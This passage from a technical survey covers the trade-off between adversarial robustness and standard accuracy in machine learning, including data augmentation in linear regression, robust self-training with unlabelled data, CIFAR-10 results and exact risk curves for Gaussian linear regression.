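Raghunathan and colleagues also show that the extra data can multiply the error by an arbitrarily large factor. They let the number of examples n grow in proportion to a parameter d. The second input has probability 1/d³, the third has probability 1/d² − 1/d³, and the first has the rest. For large d, the sample almost certainly contains only the first input. The augmented estimator is then wrong only on the third input and the standard estimator only on the second, by the same amount, so the augmented estimator's error is d − 1 times as large. As in the staircase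 theorem, the problem changes as n grows, because the second and third inputs become rarer faster than the sample expands. With fixed probabilities, all three inputs would eventually appear and determine the weights.

### Which perturbations qualify

A perturbation x′ of x is consistent in this model only if the change is orthogonal to θ*, that is, (x′ − x)ᵀθ* = 0. A full ball around x includes inconsistent points such as x + εθ*/‖θ*‖, whose correct output differs from that of x by ε‖θ*‖. Letting the adversary use the whole ball therefore changes the problem, and a trade-off then appears even for inputs with equal variance in all directions, according to earlier work summarized in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023).

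The theorem's perturbation sets are flat slices on which the true output is constant. Standard attacks on images instead use a ball and assume the label stays correct throughout it, so the theorem does not literally describe them. A classifier or a staircase function can be constant on a ball without being constant everywhere, but a linear function cannot.

Consistent perturbations can still raise the error, because they can move an input any distance in an unseen direction if a move in a seen direction offsets the change in output. The change (1, 1, −1) in the example does this, adding 1 to the output through the first coordinate and subtracting 1 through the third.

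### The effect of label noise

When labels are noisy, augmentation can raise the error even if the covariance is the identity. Suppose the training label in the three-dimensional example has noise with variance σ², and the perturbed copy has the same noisy label. With Σ equal to the identity, the expected error is 1 + σ² for the standard estimator and 0.5 + 1.5σ² for the augmented one. Augmentation therefore raises the error when σ² exceeds 1, because it copies the noise into two more coordinates.

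*On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the distance between estimated and true parameters, which amounts to setting Σ to the identity. Let z be the part of the extra input orthogonal to the original data. Without noise, adding the point lowers the squared error by (zᵀθ*)²/‖z‖², which is ½ in the example. With noise, the variance of the estimate can rise in proportion to 1/‖z‖². If z is short, the learner needs large weights to fit any noise that the known directions do not account for.

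Oravkin and Rebeschini construct noisy problems in which the minimum-norm rule predicts arbitrarily worse than the best interpolant that depends linearly on the outputs. That interpolant uses Σ and the signal-to-noise ratio, but in their simulations, an approximation that estimated both from the training data alone performed almost as well.

### Invariance and augmentation in later work

Forcing a model to ignore a truly irrelevant feature can have the same effect. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied noiseless minimum-norm regression with a redundant feature s. The output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2.

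Without s, the learner predicts 2z₁. With s, weights of 1 on z₁ and s give a smaller norm, so the learner predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. Removing s therefore raises the error whenever α lies between 0 and 4. Removing s is also a case of augmentation, because adding a copy of the example with s set to zero and the label unchanged forces the weight on s to zero.

Khani and Liang also show that the effect can differ between groups of test inputs. In an example with two unseen features, a learner that uses the redundant feature s gives the first unseen feature the right weight but gives the second a weight of −2 instead of 2. Removing s raises the error for a group in which the first unseen feature varies most and lowers it for a group in which the second varies most. No condition on the true weights alone can guarantee that removing s lowers the error. If the weights that define s are proportional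 to those that define the output, removing s never lowers it.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, added label noise and considered true functions that do not change under a group of transformations, such as rotations. Training on every transformed copy of each example is then equivalent to using only the d₀ invariant features out of d. For Gaussian inputs with any covariance, this lowers the expected error from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) when n exceeds d + 1.

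With fewer examples than features, augmentation can do harm even if Σ is the identity. For a true vector of length 1 and large n and d₀, with d₀ > n, Lawrence and colleagues give the augmented learner's error as

(1 − n/d₀) + σ²n/(d₀ − n)

The standard learner's error follows from the same formula with d in place of d₀. With n = 100, d = 1,000 and d₀ = 110, the errors are about 0.09 + 10σ² with augmentation and 0.9 + 0.11σ² without. If there is no noise, augmentation removes nine tenths of the error, in line with the safe condition of Raghunathan and colleagues. If σ² is above roughly 0.08, augmentation raises the error, because the invariance leaves barely more features than examples, which is where interpolation is most sensitive to noise. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) likewise reports that augmentation can shift the peak in the error curve, by an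 amount that depends on the number of copies. With 2,000 examples, the errors would be about 0.06σ² with augmentation and σ² without, so in this example augmentation does harm only when the sample is small.

Augmentation can also be harmful when invariant features are strongly correlated with other features, because it prevents the learner from using those other features. Lawrence and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated copies of ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 three-dimensional object models, reduced accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%. The same augmentation mostly helped or made little difference on two sets of molecules. These comparisons do not vary the amount of training data, so they cannot show whether the drop on ModelNet40 would disappear with more data.

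When augmentation may change the input distribution, overparameterised regression is "more unforgiving" than classification or regression with ample data, according to *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022). Common methods such as masking random parts of an input tend to equalise the covariance eigenvalues that the learner faces during training. This differs from having an identity covariance in the population because the test inputs keep their original, unequal eigenvalues, so augmentation can add bias in the directions that matter most.

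Practitioners can also drop the assumption that the model interpolates, meaning that it fits its training data perfectly. Experiments in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) show that regularisation, which prevents interpolation, can improve both standard and robust error in noiseless linear classification. Robust overfitting persisted in these experiments even when all the training perturbations were consistent.

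*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives the most general error formulas so far. They cover almost any augmentation method and any network in which only the last layer is trained, provided the number of features grows at most in proportion to the number of examples. In the paper's experiments, augmentation often reduced variance without steadily increasing bias. Like the theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues, the formulas require the covariance of the true data, which cannot be estimated well from a small training set.

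## Robust self-training: using unlabelled data to remove the cost

The covariance Σ depends only on the inputs, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper to collect than labelled data. Robust self-training uses this fact. A standard model first learns from the labelled examples and assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled input. A second model then trains robustly on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together.

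Four groups proposed methods of this kind in 2019 to raise robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues proved in 2020 that robust self-training also removes the loss of standard accuracy in noiseless linear regression.

### Robust accuracy can need many more examples

The 2019 proposals built on a result about sample sizes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper studies two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input from class y is Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε.

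With a single labelled example (x, y), the linear classifier with weights yx has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. To reach a robust error of 1%, it is enough to use the average of yᵢxᵢ over roughly ε²√d examples as the weights, provided that ε is at most ¼. When ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can reach this robust error with many fewer examples. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than always predicting the same class.

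Two formulas from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) help to explain the difference. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the standard error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖)

and the robust error is the probability that it exceeds

(μᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖)

Here ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, which appears because the best attack moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. An average of a few examples is mostly noise, but its small component along μ adds up over thousands of coordinates and gives good standard accuracy. The adversary, however, benefits from every weight, including those that are pure noise.

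For illustration, let d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = ¼, with every coordinate of μ equal to 1. The noise is slightly too high for the 1% guarantee with one example. The formulas give roughly the following errors.

| Labelled examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 0.3% |

This result concerns robust accuracy and does not by itself explain why robust training lowers standard accuracy. In this regime, the weight vector μ has almost perfect standard and robust accuracy, and Carmon and colleagues note that any sufficiently accurate standard classifier is also robust.

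How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the distribution and the model class. Schmidt and colleagues give a second example, with coordinates of +1 or −1, in which robust linear classifiers again need many more training samples than standard ones. Rounding each coordinate before adding them, as in Nakkiran's example, removes the difference.

### Supplying the extra examples without labels

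A predictor is robust at an input if it is right there and gives the same answer at every permitted perturbation. Checking the second property requires no label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, express this as a bound:

R(f) ≤ S(f) + P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x))

If f(x′) is wrong, then either f(x) is wrong or the perturbation has changed the prediction. Labelled examples are needed only for the first kind of error, S(f), while unlabelled inputs can reduce the second. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) makes the same division and points out that the second term is larger in practice, as in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

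In the Gaussian problem, unlabelled inputs can replace almost all the labels:

- Carmon and colleagues choose the noise level so that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. When d is large, 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples then bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%. With self-training, n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones achieve the same.
- Uesato and colleagues need one label and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled inputs for a robust error of 1%. They assume much less noise, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32.
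- Zhai and colleagues also need only one label, but their guarantee requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d. They find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to μ or −μ, and use the label to choose the sign.

Carmon and colleagues describe the remaining proposal, by Najafi and colleagues, as a method that gives unlabelled inputs soft labels, which spread weight over several classes according to an adversarial loss.

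In the illustration above, self-training works even though a classifier trained on one example mislabels 16% of new inputs. Averaging each input times its pseudo-label gives (0.84 − 0.16)μ = 0.68μ plus noise. The wrong labels shorten the signal but barely change its direction, and the length of θ does not affect a linear classifier's predictions. The signal is weaker relative to the noise, though, so each pseudo-labelled input counts for about 0.68² = 0.46 of a labelled one. One labelled example and 65 unlabelled inputs therefore give the same robust error as 30 labelled examples, about 0.3%.

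Inputs that belong to neither class weaken the signal in the same way. Carmon and colleagues prove that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, self-training needs about 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half are relevant, it needs four times as many inputs, including twice as many relevant ones.

### The algorithm and its four losses

Robust self-training has two stages:

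1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples and use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a new model to minimise a weighted sum of four average losses.

| | Loss at the input itself | Loss at the worst point in its perturbation set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | ℓ(f(x), y) | max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) |
| Unlabelled inputs | ℓ(f(x), pseudo-label) | max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), pseudo-label) |

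Several familiar methods are special cases. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the top right loss, and standard self-training uses only the two on the left. Carmon and colleagues replaced the losses on the right with the penalty from the training method TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019), which penalises the largest change in the predicted class probabilities within B(x). This penalty does not depend on the label.

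Pseudo-labels come from a standard model because the first stage needs only accurate labels for unperturbed inputs. If robust training lowers standard accuracy, a robust model would label these inputs less accurately.

For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues simplify the second stage. The true vector θ* fits every labelled example, and its predictions are constant on every perturbation set. They therefore require the new estimator to have these properties exactly. The pseudo-labels may be wrong, so the estimator only has to match them as closely as the requirements allow. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, it minimises

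E[(xᵀθ − xᵀθ₀)²] = (θ − θ₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ₀)

subject to

xᵢᵀθ = yᵢ for every labelled example

(x′ − x)ᵀθ = 0 for every input x and every x′ in B(x)

Here θ₀ is the model that supplied the pseudo-labels. It can be any vector that fits the labelled data, including the standard estimator. Σ penalises deviations from θ₀ most in the directions that affect predictions most.

There may be infinitely many perturbations, but at most d of these constraints are independent. Raghunathan and colleagues give a procedure that finds enough of them by searching for a perturbation that changes the current estimator's output, adding the corresponding constraint, solving the problem again and repeating until no such perturbation remains. Each new constraint is independent of the earlier ones, so the procedure needs at most about d rounds.

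### Why self-training cannot raise the error

The theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues states that, under these conditions,

S(self-trained estimator) ≤ S(θ₀)

R(self-trained estimator) = S(self-trained estimator)

The equality holds because the estimator's predictions are constant on every perturbation set, which leaves the adversary nothing to exploit.

The inequality has a short geometric proof. The proof defines the squared distance between two parameter vectors a and b as (a − b)ᵀΣ(a − b), which is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The standard error S(θ) is the squared distance from θ to θ*. The vectors that satisfy all the constraints form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. This set contains θ* because the labels have no noise and the perturbations are consistent.

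The self-trained estimator is the point of the flat set closest to θ₀. The line from θ₀ to that point therefore meets the flat set at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

S(θ₀) = S(self-trained estimator) + E[(xᵀθ₀ − xᵀθ)²]

where θ in the last term is the self-trained estimator. The last term cannot be negative, so self-training cannot raise the standard error. The equation also gives the exact size of the improvement, which equals the mean squared disagreement between the two models. A learner could measure that on unlabelled inputs alone.

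The augmented estimator is also the vector closest to the standard estimator among those that fit the augmented data, but closest in Euclidean distance. Moving from the standard estimator to this vector never increases the Euclidean distance to θ*, but it can increase the distance measured by Σ, and that distance determines the standard error.

### The three-dimensional example and the staircase

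In the earlier example, the standard estimator is (0, 0, 1), the augmented estimator is (½, ½, 1), and Σ has diagonal entries 1 and 9 for the first two coordinates. The constraints allow only vectors of the form (t, 1 − t, 1). The squared distance from the standard estimator is

t² + 9(1 − t)²

which is smallest at t = 0.9. The self-trained estimator is therefore (0.9, 0.1, 1). When θ* = (1, 0, 1), its standard error is 0.1² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.1, compared with 1 for the standard estimator and 2.5 for the augmented one. The disagreement between the self-trained and standard estimators is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, which accounts exactly for the fall from 1 to 0.1. The self-trained estimator's robust error is also 0.1, whereas the standard estimator's is about 3.6.

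The theorem compares self-training only with standard training, and the augmented estimator can still be better than both. The vector θ* = (0, 1, 1) produces the same training data and so the same three estimators:

| True parameters θ* | Standard estimator's error | Augmented estimator's error | Self-trained estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 9 | 2.5 | 8.1 |

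Self-training stays closest to the standard estimator in the second coordinate, where errors matter most, so it works well only if the standard estimator is accurate there. When it isn't, as in the second row, self-training removes only a tenth of the error, while the augmented estimator removes almost three quarters.

Unlimited unlabelled data does not remove the error of 0.1 in the first row either, because the calculation already assumes that Σ is known exactly. Removing that error requires a second labelled input, as it did for the augmented estimator.

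In the staircase example, the standard model is good. Standard training fits a straight line, and pseudo-labels from that line provide heights for the unsampled stairs, so the robust learner's curve no longer levels off at the edge of the labelled data. In the symmetric version, where perturbations go to k − ε and k + ε with equal probability, the line's errors on the two sides cancel. With unlimited unlabelled inputs and no noise, the linear form of self-training then recovers the exact staircase.

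In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues tested self-training on the noisy staircase with 1,000 unlabelled inputs. Self-training achieved about the same standard error as standard training on the same labelled examples, and removed most of the accuracy loss that robust training had caused.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most images in the collection do not belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish those classes from everything else and selected the 50,000 best-scoring images for each class. A standard network with 96.0% test accuracy then assigned pseudo-labels to the resulting 500,000 images.

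Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare several training methods at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Training method | Labelled images only | With 500,000 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison does better than these self-trained models on both measures. But they show that unlabelled data can raise both accuracies at once. Standard accuracy rose by 4.5 points for adversarial training and 5.7 points for TRADES. (The rise for TRADES may be slightly smaller, as Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues both give its standard accuracy without unlabelled data as 84.9%.)

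Both the standard and the robust loss on the unlabelled images matter. Standard self-training, which omits the robust loss, gave almost no robustness. Consistency training penalises changes in the prediction under perturbation but does not require the prediction to match a pseudo-label. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy of 83.2% was below that of ordinary adversarial training. These results fit the theorem, in which the constraints provide robustness and the pseudo-labels keep the estimator close to the standard one.

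However, a fair test of whether robust training still lowers accuracy requires training the standard model on the unlabelled images too. With labelled data alone, adversarial training was 7.9 points less accurate than standard training. When both methods also used the unlabelled images, the gap was 4.6 points. For TRADES, the gap fell from 11.2 to 6.7 points. Unlabelled data therefore removed about 40% of the gap in each case.

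In linear regression, standard self-training changes nothing, because the standard estimator already fits its own predictions perfectly. The linear theorem therefore implies that the robustly self-trained estimator is at least as accurate as the standard self-trained one, even when both use the same data. On CIFAR-10 at this ε, however, the robustly self-trained model was less accurate.

Smaller perturbations gave better results. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network at two further values of ε and averaged over two runs:

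| ε | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 95.58% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 95.15% |

These are standard accuracies. At ε = 2/255, robust self-training also raised robust accuracy from 77.87% to 83.50%. Its standard accuracy was 0.52 points higher than the standard model's, but the standard model had no unlabelled images. Standard self-training alone gained 1.2 points on the larger network in the table above, so the loss of standard accuracy from robust training at this ε is small but may not be zero.

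Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the small-ε tests with as little as a tenth of the labelled images. Self-training had a lower standard error than standard training at every sample size. Its advantage over adversarial training was largest with the fewest labels, as the theory predicts. But the classifier that selected the unlabelled images was trained on CIFAR-10 labels, so these tests probably used more label information than the sample sizes suggest.

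Self-training can also help when robust training does not lower standard accuracy. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Self-training raised it further, to 95.8%, and increased robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### Noisy labels and wrong pseudo-labels

The theorem requires the labels to be correct, though the pseudo-labels can be wrong. If the labels contain noise, θ* no longer fits them exactly, and the nearest vector that does may be further from θ* than the standard estimator is.

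In the three-dimensional example, suppose the training label has noise with variance σ², and θ* = (1, 0, 1). Leaving out the third coordinate, which contributes equally to both, the expected error is 1 for the standard estimator and 0.1 + 0.9σ² for the self-trained one. Noise therefore reduces the benefit of self-training, but makes it harmful only when σ² exceeds 1, which means that the noise is larger than the true output. In the general algorithm, the weighted losses also allow the model to miss a noisy label instead of fitting it exactly.

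Most of the evidence on how wrong pseudo-labels affect neural networks concerns robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 16,000 pseudo-labelled ones, and varied the quality of the model that produced the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy barely changed as the proportion of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used only the labelled images. They suggest that the extra images mainly teach the network to give stable predictions, and that an image can help with this even if its label is wrong.

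Standard accuracy is more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels than robustness is. When Uesato and colleagues used pseudo-labels for standard training, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.78 points. A model that reproduces its teacher's predictions also reproduces the mistakes among them. Robust self-training therefore needs accurate pseudo-labels to remove the drop in standard accuracy, even if rough ones are enough to improve robustness.

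The SVHN data set of photographed house numbers allows a direct comparison between pseudo-labels and true labels. It has about 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. Carmon and colleagues trained robustly on the main set alone, then with the extra images added, using either pseudo-labels or true labels for them. Standard accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 97.5% with true labels. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0% and 86.4%, respectively. Almost all of the improvement came from the additional inputs. However, the standard model was already accurate on this data set, so it must have mislabelled few of the extra images.

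Adding new images also helped more than augmenting existing ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two strong data augmentation methods on the labelled CIFAR-10 images alone and found essentially no improvement in their robustly trained models.

### Unlabelled data from another distribution

The theorem assumes that the learner knows Σ for the test inputs. In practice, the learner has to estimate Σ from a finite number of unlabelled inputs, which may also come from a different distribution. Both problems cause errors in the estimate.

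In the example with θ* = (1, 0, 1), only the ratio r of the second diagonal entry to the first matters, as long as the estimated covariance is diagonal. The true ratio is 9. A learner that uses r instead obtains an error of

10 / (1 + r)²

This error is 0.1 at r = 9. At r = 1 it is 2.5, the same as the augmented estimator's error. Self-training improves on the standard estimator's error of 1 whenever r is above about 2.2, so the learner can underestimate the ratio by a factor of four and still do no worse than the standard estimator. If the unlabelled data came from a sufficiently different distribution, self-training would raise the standard error, even with unlimited inputs and no noise.

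Uesato and colleagues observed such harm with real images. They used web searches for the names of the CIFAR-10 classes to choose images from 80 Million Tiny Images, ranked the results by a standard classifier's confidence, and kept sets of three sizes. They trained with pseudo-labels and a penalty for unstable predictions. The robust accuracies below are for ε = 8/255, under a stronger attack than in the earlier comparison.

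| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 unlabelled images added | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 unlabelled images added | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images added | 78.34% | 48.99% |

The largest set lowered both accuracies, and standard accuracy fell by more than six points compared with using no unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of irrelevant images among the lower-ranked ones. The 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues chose from the same collection raised both accuracies. Their selection method had a category for irrelevant images, which may explain the difference, although the two groups also used different networks and training methods.

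Unlabelled data can improve robustness even when some of the images are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues mixed random images into their unlabelled set and still found a noticeable gain in robustness when only half the images were relevant. With 4,000 labelled images, Uesato and colleagues found that adding 32,000 unlabelled images from the web collection raised robust accuracy by 16.2 points. The same number of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images raised it by 5.5 points more. Imperfect data are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. A model trained with all of CIFAR-10's labels has less to gain from such data and can lose accuracy. Later researchers have also trained on generated images, which avoids searching a web collection for relevant ones.

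### Perturbation sets and networks

The linear proof also depends on consistent perturbations. If the adversary could choose any perturbation in a ball, the constraints would force every weight to zero, and self-training would have no solution if any training label were nonzero. This restriction does not apply to image classifiers, but some of their remaining loss of accuracy at ε = 8/255 may come from perturbed images that no longer fit their labels, like those in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

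The geometric argument may not extend to networks. It relies on convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains the truth never increases the distance to the truth. But the functions that a network of fixed size can represent do not generally form a convex set, so the robust network closest to the standard one may be less accurate than the standard one, even with perfect knowledge of the input distribution.

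More unlabelled data might reduce the remaining trade-off. Carmon and colleagues found diminishing returns, with 100,000 unlabelled images giving roughly half the robustness gain of 500,000, but they warn that difficulties in tuning the training procedure obscured the trend. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data could completely remove the trade-off in settings other than linear regression.

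## Gaussian linear regression: exact curves for a norm-bounded adversary

The theorem on self-training does not apply if the adversary can move an input anywhere in a ball around it. Part of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy then remains even with unlimited data. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates both this part and the part that depends on the sample size.

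### The model and its two risks

Each input x consists of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the population covariance is the identity. The output y is xᵀθ* plus Gaussian noise with variance pσ², where the true vector θ* has squared length pV². Signal and noise both grow with p, so every risk below is divided by p to keep it finite.

The adversary may add to x any vector δ of Euclidean length at most ε, while the target stays y. An input has length about √p, so with p = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the attack changes the input by less than 2% of its length. But the adversary can point all of δ along θ*, which shifts the prediction xᵀθ* by half its standard deviation.

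For a linear predictor, the best attack has a simple formula. Adding δ changes the prediction by δᵀθ, which lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖. The adversary reaches either end by choosing δ parallel to θ, and picks the sign that makes the existing error larger. Hence

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)ᵀθ)² = (|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)²

Adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand side over the training examples. The loss is convex in θ, so, as in the staircase example, failed optimisation cannot explain the results.

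On a fresh input, the error y − xᵀθ is Gaussian with mean zero, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Squaring out the formula above therefore gives the standard risk S and the robust risk R, which is the robust error for squared loss:

S(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ*‖²/p

R(θ) = S(θ) + ε²‖θ‖²/p + 2√(2/π) × ε × (‖θ‖/√p) × √S(θ)

Unlike the standard error in the earlier section on linear regression, S here includes the label noise, so its lowest possible value is σ².

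### Why unlimited data do not remove the cost

The standard risk is lowest at θ*, but the other two terms of the robust risk also depend on the length of θ, because the adversary can change the prediction less when θ is shorter. Among all vectors at a given distance from θ*, the shortest lies on the line from θ* to zero, so the best trade-offs have the form sθ*, with s between 0 and 1.

The table shows these compromises for σ = V = 1 and a test-time adversary with ε = 0.5. The last column gives the ε that a learner with unlimited data would have to train with to reach each compromise.

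| Scale s | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.5 | Training ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.89 or more |

The minimiser of the robust risk is the true vector scaled to about 52% of its length. Compared with the true vector, it lowers the robust risk from 2.05 to 1.76 but raises the standard risk from 1 to 1.23. These values are calculated from the exact distribution, so the trade-off persists however much data is available.

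As the estimate shrinks from θ*, the standard risk S grows with the square of the distance from θ*, while the robust risk at first falls roughly in proportion to that distance. Shrinking by 10% therefore raises the standard risk by only 0.01. Because of this difference, some conflict between the two risks exists for every positive ε as long as the labels are noisy.

The earlier argument about a shared optimum fails here because the ball contains inconsistent perturbations, which change the true output. The robust risk compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the original output, so it favors predictors that respond too weakly to real changes in the input.

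Without label noise, the persistent trade-off disappears when the adversary is weak. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, notes that in some least-squares problems the most robust predictor equals the true vector below a threshold radius. Here, with σ = 0, the formula for R puts that threshold at √(2/π), or about 0.8. The true vector makes no errors on clean inputs. Shrinking it slightly creates errors proportional to the shrinkage, and when ε is below this threshold, these errors raise the adversarial risk more than the shorter vector lowers it.

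### The Pareto frontier and the finite-sample curves

The Pareto frontier consists of the pairs of standard and robust risk at which neither can be lowered without raising the other. The first five rows of the table lie on it. The last row does not, because s = 0.52 gives lower standard and robust risk than always predicting zero. Javanmard and colleagues trace the frontier by minimising λS + R for every weight λ ≥ 0. Large values of λ give predictors close to θ*, and λ = 0 gives the most robust one.

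A learner with a finite sample can trace a curve of its own. It trains at many values of ε, and every resulting predictor faces the same adversary at test time. The whole curve lies above and to the right of the frontier, because the learner has to estimate the direction of θ* from noisy data as well as choose its length. Ordinary least squares, the case ε = 0 in training, shows the size of this effect. When n is larger than p, its standard risk is

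σ² × (n/p) / (n/p − 1)

For σ = V = 1 and ten examples per parameter, the standard risk is 1.11 instead of 1, and the robust risk at ε = 0.5 is 2.28 instead of 2.05. With two examples per parameter, these risks are 2.00 and 4.10.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that this distance vanishes when n and p first grow at a fixed ratio and n/p then goes to infinity. For every point on the frontier, training at some ε gives standard and robust risks that converge to that point. This happens because the average training loss approaches the robust risk at the training ε, and some sθ* minimises that risk. As the training ε rises from zero to its test-time value, s falls continuously from 1 to its most robust value, so the risks of sθ* pass through every point on the frontier.

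More data therefore moves the learner's curve towards the frontier, which stays fixed. The second and later rows of the table show a trade-off that remains however large the sample is.

### Reducing the problem to five numbers

Between these extremes, the trained vector has no explicit formula. Javanmard and colleagues don't need one, because both risks depend only on two lengths, ‖θ − θ*‖ and ‖θ‖, and in high dimensions these are almost the same for every random training set.

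The proof first treats the n training errors as separate variables, tied to θ by n equations, and gives each equation a Lagrange multiplier. Training then becomes a min-max problem, which minimises the objective over the training errors and the scaled estimation error z = (θ − θ*)/√p, and maximises it over the vector u of multipliers. The random n × p data matrix X appears only in the product uᵀXz.

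The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which extends an older inequality by Yehoram Gordon, allows a simpler term in place of this product:

‖z‖ gᵀu + ‖u‖ hᵀz

Here g and h are new Gaussian vectors with n and p entries, so the simpler game uses n + p random numbers instead of n × p. The theorem requires a Gaussian matrix, bounded choices for both players, and an objective that is convex for the minimising player and concave for the other. Under these conditions, if the length of the best z converges to some value in the simpler game, it converges to the same value in the original one.

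In the simpler game, a player who has fixed a vector's length can compute its best direction directly. Sums over thousands of independent random terms are close to their expected values. This leaves five numbers to find: the length α of the estimation error z, the length β of the multiplier vector, the length γ of another vector from rewriting the penalty on ‖θ‖, and two auxiliary numbers that let us replace lengths with squared lengths, which are easier to work with. Minimising over two of the five and maximising over the other three gives a unique solution that depends only on n/p, σ, V and ε.

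The standard risk of the trained model is then σ² + α². A second formula gives the length of the trained vector and therefore the robust risk. Both results are limits for infinitely large n and p, but gradient descent gave nearly the same risks in simulations with p = 1,000.

### More data turn a benefit into a cost

The next table shows how the two risks change as the number of examples per parameter rises, again with σ = V = 1. Adversarial training and the test-time adversary both use ε = 0.5. The values come from solving the limiting equations numerically. Each cell gives the standard risk, then the robust risk.

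| n/p | Least squares | Adversarial training | Tuned ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 2.40 / 4.20 | 1.78 / 2.33 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.88 / 3.32 | 1.62 / 2.34 |
| 2 | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.42 / 2.31 | 1.41 / 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.11 / 2.28 | 1.25 / 1.84 | 1.10 / 2.12 |
| unlimited | 1.00 / 2.05 | 1.23 / 1.76 | 1.00 / 2.05 |

(When n/p is below 1, "least squares" means the minimum-norm interpolant.)

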